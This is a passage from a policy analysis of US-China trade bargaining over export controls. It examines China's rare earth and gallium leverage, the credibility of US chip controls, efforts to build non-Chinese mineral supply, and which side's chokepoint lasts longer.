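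MOFCOM had already extended the rare earth suspension on 9 November, a week before the US rule, so only the gallium decision is evidence of how Beijing responded to the rule. That evidence is fairly strong, because MOFCOM could have retaliated by letting the gallium suspension lapse on 27 November. It extended the suspension even though the Commerce Department had put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian entities on the Entity List the day before.

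Chinese scholars describe this as restraint that leaves China able to retaliate. Zhou Mi, a researcher at MOFCOM's academy, told The Straits Times that different US agencies have "different practices" and that Beijing was waiting patiently for Washington to decide what it wanted. He said China still had many options. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case the next US measure went further.

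Scholars would probably say the same if Beijing were simply reluctant to use its controls, but events in August 2026 make their account more credible. China responded to measures by the US Federal Communications Commission and Department of Homeland Security with stricter export controls on drone technology, an investigation into imported office equipment and penalties on six US entities. MOFCOM described the package as restrained, according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). Beijing was therefore willing to retaliate during the truce, but it chose goods other than the critical minerals.

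China also had a lot to lose in November. Xi wants stable relations before a Communist Party leadership congress in 2027, and a US investigation into Chinese overcapacity could soon bring new tariffs. Analysts quoted in AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) thought Xi had strengthened his position during the year, while Trump had gained little from their three summits. Huang's return to Nvidia, which Trump had lobbied for, gave China another reason to wait. Wilder thinks China had probably planned the extension before Huang's return, but may have announced it early as a message to Trump.

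Beijing may also be retaliating by slowing approvals for American buyers under the April 2025 licence requirements. Any slowdown would appear in customs data only later.

The next few weeks will test the leverage again. Both Chinese suspensions run out in January 2027, and data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February to get a US licence. MOFCOM must therefore decide whether to renew both suspensions before the US rule fully applies to those data centres, and could offer renewal in exchange for generous licensing. Trump and Xi are also due to meet at a Group of 20 summit in Florida in December. If Washington softens the rule, it will be hard to tell whether minerals or lobbying was the reason. American technology executives were already likely to seek more leniency for their companies in Shenzhen, according to The Business Times' *AI chips, rare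 earths and trade* (2026).

### Which side can afford to escalate

Analysts disagree about which government has escalation dominance, the ability to inflict more harm at each step of a conflict than the other side can match. McGuire thinks the United States has it in technology. In response to Announcement No. 61, he proposed that the United States require a licence for every chip of 14 nanometres or below shipped to China, including chips inside other products. He told Schneider and Ottinger that, applied strictly, this would mean no iPhones and no computers. China's two largest companies, Tencent and Alibaba, also depend heavily on US technology. If the dispute spread, Washington could restrict Chinese banks' access to dollars.

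McGuire did not expect that the United States would have to carry out the threat. He wanted the US requirement to start on 1 December 2025, the same day as most of China's requirements, and thought both sides' requirements would then probably disappear. He thought China had grown bolder because Washington had not responded forcefully before. He recalled that private warnings under Biden had helped deter a larger escalation over rare earths.

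Chris Miller says the United States could shut down much of China's chip production because Chinese factories need more foreign materials than American ones need from China. But China can respond in other industries, as it did with its magnet controls in April 2025. Miller thinks China's political system lets it ignore short-term losses in living standards more easily than the United States can. He also doubts that a US threat to require licenses for most chips would be credible, since the licensing would disrupt supply chains for smartphones and many other products.

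McGuire replied that Chinese carmakers such as BYD and Xiaomi would suffer too if they needed a licence to buy from TSMC. Jordan Schneider, who conducted the interview, pointed out that the White House had tolerated considerable economic pain from its own tariffs. Miller answered that the tariffs' effects were spread thinly and hard to see in economic data, while a threat to car production caused an immediate political reaction.

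The October 2025 truce fits Miller's view better. Both sides' rules went away, as McGuire had predicted, but Washington never adopted his licence requirement and gave up the affiliates rule as part of the deal. The November 2026 episode is more favourable to McGuire, because the United States imposed a major control and China did not visibly respond. But China was not then trying to outlast the United States in a contest over supplies, so the episode does not show who would give way first. It does suggest that Washington's willingness to take risks varies with domestic politics. Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to remain one reason for a "muddled path" between full enforcement and a deal.

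IFP argues instead that each concession encourages the next demand, and that the United States should therefore offer lower tariffs but refuse to negotiate over technology. In May 2025 Washington imposed controls on chip design software and then revoked them, and by September China was asking for the removal of all export controls. This sequence fits the argument, but the affiliates rule came between the US concession and China's October package, and may have provoked the package. Beijing's decision to wait in November 2026 also counts against the simplest version of the argument, because two earlier deals that included US concessions on export controls had given it good reason to expect that pressure would work.

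### What bargaining does to the chip controls

The US government justified its chip controls as protection against China's military modernisation. CSIS says officials traditionally changed such controls only when an adversary's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and never in trade negotiations. Once Washington had traded some controls for rare earth licences, other governments had reason to doubt both the security argument and how long any control would last.

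Allies have the most to lose from a reversal. CSIS notes that BIS claimed authority over the Dutch firm ASML's chipmaking machines until the Netherlands adopted comparable controls. When a government restricts its companies at Washington's request, they lose sales, and the government is left exposed if Washington later makes a separate deal with Beijing. CSIS expects this to make joint controls harder to organise, although they are the most effective way to deny China technology.

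Temporary controls can also do lasting damage. The ban on chip design software lasted only a few weeks, but CSIS reports that Beijing shifted funding to domestic developers and kept pushing for independence after Washington lifted it. The United States thus gave China a stronger reason to replace American software without keeping the restriction in place.

Some AI governance proposals to slow the development of the most advanced AI systems depend on US chip controls to hold China back at the same time. Rhodium Group attributes this reasoning to Anthropic, among others. Such plans are much less reliable if the White House might relax the controls to end a magnet shortage.

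The November rule may restore some credibility. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, said in its *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that the most advanced American AI chips are "simply not for sale" to China. But other governments will probably judge by whether the rule survives the next round of talks.

McGuire advises the United States to retaliate with measures that it would not otherwise adopt and is willing to withdraw. If it uses a security measure it already wants, he says, it will have to drop that measure when China backs down and may be unable to restore it. IFP similarly wants Washington to say openly which controls are negotiable. Neither proposal fully prevents security controls from becoming bargaining chips. US officials did not offer the affiliates rule as one, but China made it one by retaliating against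 it. To keep such a rule out of negotiations, Washington has to accept the harm from the retaliation.

CSIS proposes that the United States and China negotiate limits on export controls in general, instead of trading concessions on chips for concessions on rare earths. The talks would cover standards for adding goods to control lists, procedures for listing and removing companies, checks on end users, and how far each country's rules apply abroad. China modelled its system on the American one, so officials would at least be discussing similar rules. Agreed procedures for listing companies might have made the dispute over the affiliates rule easier to contain.

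CSIS admits that the talks could be difficult. Common procedures would not settle the main disagreement, which is whether the United States may try to slow Chinese AI at all. Limits on extraterritorial reach would probably be the hardest to agree on. China could give up most of Announcement No. 61 without losing anything it now uses, whereas the United States would have to narrow a rule designed to cover data centres in other countries.

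## How long the leverage can last

When a government uses a chokepoint, it gives buyers a reason to find other suppliers. Shortages raise prices, so mines and refineries that could not compete with Chinese ones may become profitable. Governments that fear another cutoff subsidise them, while manufacturers build up stocks or redesign products to use less of the material. How long China's leverage lasts depends on how quickly these changes happen and how well Beijing can slow them.

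Japan's experience suggests that replacing Chinese supply can take a long time. China restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010, and *The Burn and the Choke* (Camba, 2026) reports that prices then rose as much as tenfold by some estimates. Japan responded by helping to finance Lynas, an Australian mining company. Prices later collapsed, partly because of Chinese overproduction, and Molycorp, which was trying to revive rare earth mining in the United States, went bankrupt in 2015. *Beijing's critical raw material weapon* (Teer, 2026), a paper for the EU Institute for Security Studies, credits Japanese state support with keeping Lynas's mining viable. Even so, Lynas did not produce commercial quantities of dysprosium until May 2025, at its refinery in Malaysia. It was the first company outside China to do so, CSIS reports.

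New producers are therefore vulnerable when China relaxes its controls and prices fall. China raised exports of most controlled materials again in the second half of 2025, though to lower levels than before. Teer points out that cutting supplies to zero would have prompted an all-out effort to replace them.

### New supply outside China

According to CSIS, the Trump administration had committed over $7.3 billion to rare earth projects by spring 2026. Much of this money is still uncertain, since the deals CSIS describes come close to that total only if one counts letters of intent. These include nearly $4 billion from the US Export-Import Bank and a $1.6 billion package for the mining and magnet company USA Rare Earth.

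The deal with MP Materials is firmer. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to invest $400 million in the company, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, and became its largest shareholder. It guaranteed MP at least $110 per kilogram of neodymium-praseodymium, the light rare earths used in most strong magnets, for ten years. It also promised to buy everything MP's second magnet factory produces for ten years. A further $150 million loan from the department is for expanding Mountain Pass and starting to separate heavy rare earths there. The price floor protects MP from a price collapse like the one that hurt Molycorp. The deal seems to have reassured private lenders, since J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs then provided $1 billion.

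Japan has adopted the same price floor. Teer reports that Japanese buyers will take 5,000 tonnes of neodymium-praseodymium a year from Lynas until 2038 at no less than $110 per kilogram. In return, Lynas reserves 75 percent of its heavy rare earths for Japanese industry, which limits how much its dysprosium can help American manufacturers.

US rare earth output is still small compared with demand. In 2025 the country produced 8,900 tonnes of compounds and metals, its most in decades but only about a third of what it consumed. It imported the other 18,100 tonnes, 71 percent of them from China, so China directly supplied nearly half of US consumption. Dependence on China is greater for heavy rare earths, which the Mountain Pass mine was still only preparing to separate. These figures exclude rare earths inside imported magnets and motors.

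Forecasts of how soon the United States can reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths differ widely. In October 2025 Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official, thought serious production was one to two years away. CSIS expects US-backed projects to meet a considerable part of American defence needs by the end of the decade, but is unsure whether they can also supply commercial industry. The two forecasts partly concern different things, because a company can produce serious quantities long before it meets national demand. But the longer timetable now looks more realistic. In September 2026 Gleason wrote in *Analysis-China's rare earths dominance to overshadow Trump's talks with Xi* that the United States will depend on Chinese rare earths "well into the 2030s".

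The International Energy Agency's projections, which Teer cites, also suggest that replacing Chinese supply would take a long time. By 2035, existing and planned projects outside China would meet 50 percent of non-Chinese demand for mined rare earths, 25 percent for refined rare earths and 20 percent for magnets. New subsidies could raise these shares by supporting projects the agency did not count.

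Supplying the defence industry first would make American weapons production more secure, but would do less to reduce China's leverage over chip policy. The White House was under pressure in 2025 largely because carmakers lacked magnets, and carmakers may still be waiting for non-Chinese supplies in the 2030s. Even the defence industry may not be ready by 1 January 2027, when the Pentagon will bar its contractors from using Chinese rare earth materials and magnets. CSIS thought this requirement might not be feasible without much more capacity.

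The American effort also relies heavily on MP Materials. In *Controlled scarcity*, Hsiao (2026) writes that the United States is paying to build a parallel supply chain "inside a single company". A technical failure at MP Materials could delay much of the programme.

Gallium and germanium may be easier to replace, because the quantities are small and much of the raw material comes from outside China. A project at Alcoa's operations in Western Australia is meant to produce 100 tonnes of gallium a year, more than a tenth of world output and several times official US consumption. Another in Greece is meant to reach 50 tonnes by 2028. China's share of primary germanium production has already fallen, from 83 percent in 2023 to 74 percent in 2024, according to Teer. China's near-monopoly on raw gallium had not weakened by 2025.

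Stockpiles can reduce China's leverage sooner than new mines can. Camba reports that Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets for electric and hybrid cars. A cutoff would therefore have to last much longer than the 2025 shortage to stop their production. The US government has also lent $10 billion to Project Vault, a stockpile for civilian manufacturers.

MOFCOM is trying to prevent such stockpiling. Teer reports that it refuses licences to traders it suspects of building reserves. Even companies with general licences, which cover repeated shipments, may import no more each year than their annual average over the previous three years, and no more than a quarter of that amount in any three months. These limits also make it hard for a company to expand outside China.

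### The goods made from the minerals

New mines and refineries may leave much of the dependence on China in place. Gormley, Boullenois and Melton (2026) of the Rhodium Group argue in *Critical Mineral Chokepoints Extend Far Beyond Mining and Refining* that China is just as dominant in making intermediate goods, such as wafers, magnets and battery materials. It spent a decade using its control of cheap minerals to win a larger share of this manufacturing. A country that mines its own neodymium but has no magnet factories still has to buy magnets abroad, usually from China.

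Their export figures for 2024 support the argument. The table compares the amount of minerals China exported as raw or refined materials with the amount contained in one leading manufactured product.

| Mineral | Exported as material (tonnes) | Exported in a leading product (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium | 101 | 190, in wafers |
| Neodymium-praseodymium | 5,229 | 17,394, in magnets |
| Lithium | 126,173 | 327,600, in batteries |
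| Antimony | 31,983 | 25,401, in flame retardants |

Antimony is the exception, since China exported more of it as a material than in flame retardants. New antimony smelters would therefore replace a larger share of other countries' purchases from China than new neodymium mines would.

Rhodium's estimates of China's share of intermediate manufacturing are less certain because they are based on China's share of world consumption of each refined mineral. If China consumes 70 percent of refined nickel, for example, Rhodium assumes that China makes about 70 percent of the intermediate goods containing nickel. The method cannot distinguish minerals that factories use from those that China stockpiles or ships onward.

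Gormley and colleagues describe China as dominant in gallium wafers, but Teer finds that Japan and Europe also produce substantial amounts and that China's share is not dominant. Teer also cites an estimate that China stockpiled 948 tonnes of gallium between 2005 and 2020, about 31 percent of output. If stockpiling continued, Rhodium's method would overstate how much gallium went into Chinese wafers. But Japanese and European wafer makers still need Chinese gallium, so they could lose their market to Chinese competitors in a long cutoff.

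The evidence is stronger for magnets, because estimates of China's share of magnet production do not depend on this method. The 2025 shortage was also a shortage of finished magnets, so more American ore would not have prevented it without refineries and magnet factories to process it.

Rhodium warns that protecting miners can make this problem worse. In February 2026 Washington hosted talks with 54 countries on a joint price floor for critical minerals, backed by tariffs. Under such a floor, magnet and battery makers in participating countries would pay more for materials than competitors buying from China. They would lose sales or move abroad, and the participating countries would import more finished goods in place of minerals. Governments could respond with tariffs on magnets, then motors, then turbines, but tariffs at home would not help a European carmaker competing with Chinese electric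 cars in export markets.

Japan's long effort to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths appears to have led magnet producers to move sooner to countries where they could freely use Chinese inputs. Rhodium recommends rebates for manufacturers that pay more for minerals, or measures to support demand for their products. Price floors like the one for MP Materials should do less harm if taxpayers cover the difference between the market price and the guaranteed price, because manufacturers can then keep buying at the market price.

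Subsidising the manufacturers directly would be difficult. Intermediate goods include hundreds of low-margin products, and making them requires experienced workers and specialised suppliers. Governments that cooperate on mining also compete in cars, machinery and electronics, which makes Rhodium's case for coordinated support persuasive but the support itself less likely.

### How Beijing can slow its competitors

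China has restricted exports of rare earth processing technology since 2008, according to Teer, long before the bans of December 2023. Such bans matter most for heavy rare earths, which are hard to separate because they are chemically so similar. But the main refining methods originated in the West decades ago, and Camba considers them still commercially replicable outside China. If so, the bans may have only a limited effect. The chief executive of the Belgian chemical company Solvay told a Dutch newspaper that his company could refine all 17 rare earths, but that commercial production for European customers would be unprofitable without state support. Money may therefore be a greater obstacle than access to technology, at least for companies that kept their expertise.

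Newer methods do not easily solve the problem. CSIS finds that chromatography can produce very pure rare earths but is too slow and expensive for large volumes. USA Rare Earth plans to use large amounts of acid to extract metals from low-grade Texan ore, but has not yet shown that this works cheaply at scale.

Beijing can also act against individual competitors. In June 2026 it put MP Materials and USA Rare Earth on its export control list while the two companies were in a legal dispute with each other (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Companies at core of US push to break China's rare-earth grip*). One market analysis called the listing largely symbolic for magnet exports, which is plausible because both companies aim to replace Chinese magnets and are unlikely to buy many of them. The listing could still hurt them if they need Chinese dysprosium, terbium or equipment before their own plants are running.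 A month before the listing, Gormley and colleagues warned that Beijing might use export controls to obstruct foreign alternatives, citing its action against the Japanese magnet maker TDK.

Enforcement abroad is harder. In February 2025, the Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* judged that MOFCOM probably could not stop other countries from reselling banned minerals to the United States. Rhodium agrees that the ministry has lacked qualified staff abroad to check who uses Chinese materials, but reports that Beijing is working to fix this. MOFCOM's February 2026 restrictions on Japan also limited what foreign companies could sell to the 20 listed organisations. If the ministry learns to enforce such rules, American buyers will find it harder to obtain Chinese minerals through other countries, and the leverage will last longer.

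China could also restrict more products as its existing controls lose force. For half of the 34 materials that the EU considers critical, it mines or refines at least 70 percent of the world's supply. Teer counts 11 more materials whose export it could restrict, though one of his charts lists only nine, among them cobalt, lithium, magnesium, silicon metal and titanium. China's dual-use list already has more than 800 items, including chemicals and semiconductor wafers, and Beijing could withhold these more widely. Teer expects China's leverage to grow unless other countries cooperate more.

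Some of these options are more useful than others. As the Carnegie Endowment argues, Beijing needs products that its own companies can stop exporting without much harm and that customers cannot quickly replace. New restrictions would also encourage investment in alternatives, just as the earlier ones did.

### Whose chokepoint lasts longer

The Carnegie Endowment calls the two sides' advantages "rocks" and "chips". China controls materials near the start of the supply chain, while the United States and its allies control designs, software and machines nearer the end. Carnegie expected China's advantage to erode as its customers accepted higher costs to find other suppliers. It also thought that a mineral ban would at most cause price spikes for US industry, except in the case of magnets. It warned that no magnet supply chain outside China could fill the gap if Beijing stopped exports. The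 April 2025 controls confirmed this two months later.

Camba reaches a firmer conclusion about whose leverage would last longer if both governments applied their controls in full. He bases it on a comparison of rare earths and chips on five criteria.

| Criterion | China's rare earths | US chips |
|---|---|---|
| Durability | Pressure is strongest at first, then high prices attract new producers | Controls keep China from learning to make the most advanced technology |
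| Replaceability | Other countries have deposits and know how to refine them | US and allied firms control about 90 percent of chipmaking equipment |
| Precision | A ban also raises costs for Chinese manufacturers | Rules target chips above set performance levels |
| Feedback | Each use increases foreign support for alternatives | Chip sales pay for better chips |
| Sustainability | Pollution and rising costs make production harder to maintain | Large technology firms and investors can keep funding the lead |

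Camba concludes that rare earth pressure "burns out" while chip controls grow stronger. His argument about durability fits the investment since 2025, but his evidence on precision is weak. He cites a rise of about 40 percent in China's neodymium-praseodymium price in August 2025, yet neither metal was among the seven that MOFCOM had controlled that April. Dysprosium and terbium were on the list, and Teer reports that their European prices in 2025 were four times their Chinese prices. Export restrictions usually keep more supply at home, which helps domestic manufacturers.

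Another weakness in the argument about feedback is that stricter US export controls reduce the revenue from China that Camba expects to pay for better chips. They also give Chinese customers more reason to buy domestic equipment, much as China's mineral controls have encouraged mining elsewhere.

Chinese toolmakers are gaining ground, but unevenly. Many of those that received state investment, including NAURA, AMEC and Piotech, gained significant market share over about five years, according to CSET. Its 2026 update, based on 2025 data, finds further gains, particularly in ion implanters, etching and cleaning tools, and deposition tools, which add thin layers of material to a wafer. Lithography remains one of their weakest areas, and Chinese companies lost some of the market for assembly, testing and packaging equipment.

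Data on where Chinese chipmakers buy their tools show the same trend. Yole Group's *China's semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* describes domestic tools rapidly replacing foreign ones for etching, deposition and polishing. According to AnySilicon, the market research firm estimates that domestic suppliers' share of China's chipmaking equipment rose from 8 percent in 2021 to 23.2 percent in 2025, and expects it to reach 39 percent by 2030. Yole Group says the domestic share is lowest in lithography. American Affairs (2026) is more confident about China's progress, and expects Chinese toolmakers to have a dramatic effect on the global technology industry by the end of the decade.

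Lithography could preserve much of the US advantage even if China makes most other chipmaking tools itself, because a factory cannot print advanced chips without it. But the leading suppliers of lithography machines are ASML in the Netherlands and Nikon in Japan. As China replaces other foreign equipment, US leverage will depend more on the Dutch and Japanese governments, which China can threaten with mineral controls.

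Camba is probably right that controls on the most advanced chips will outlast those on rare earths, but China may not need its leverage to last as long. The 2025 magnet shortage stopped car production within about two months, while chip controls slow China's progress over years. If non-Chinese magnets remain scarce into the 2030s, Beijing could threaten another shortage in several more negotiations before its customers can do without Chinese magnets.
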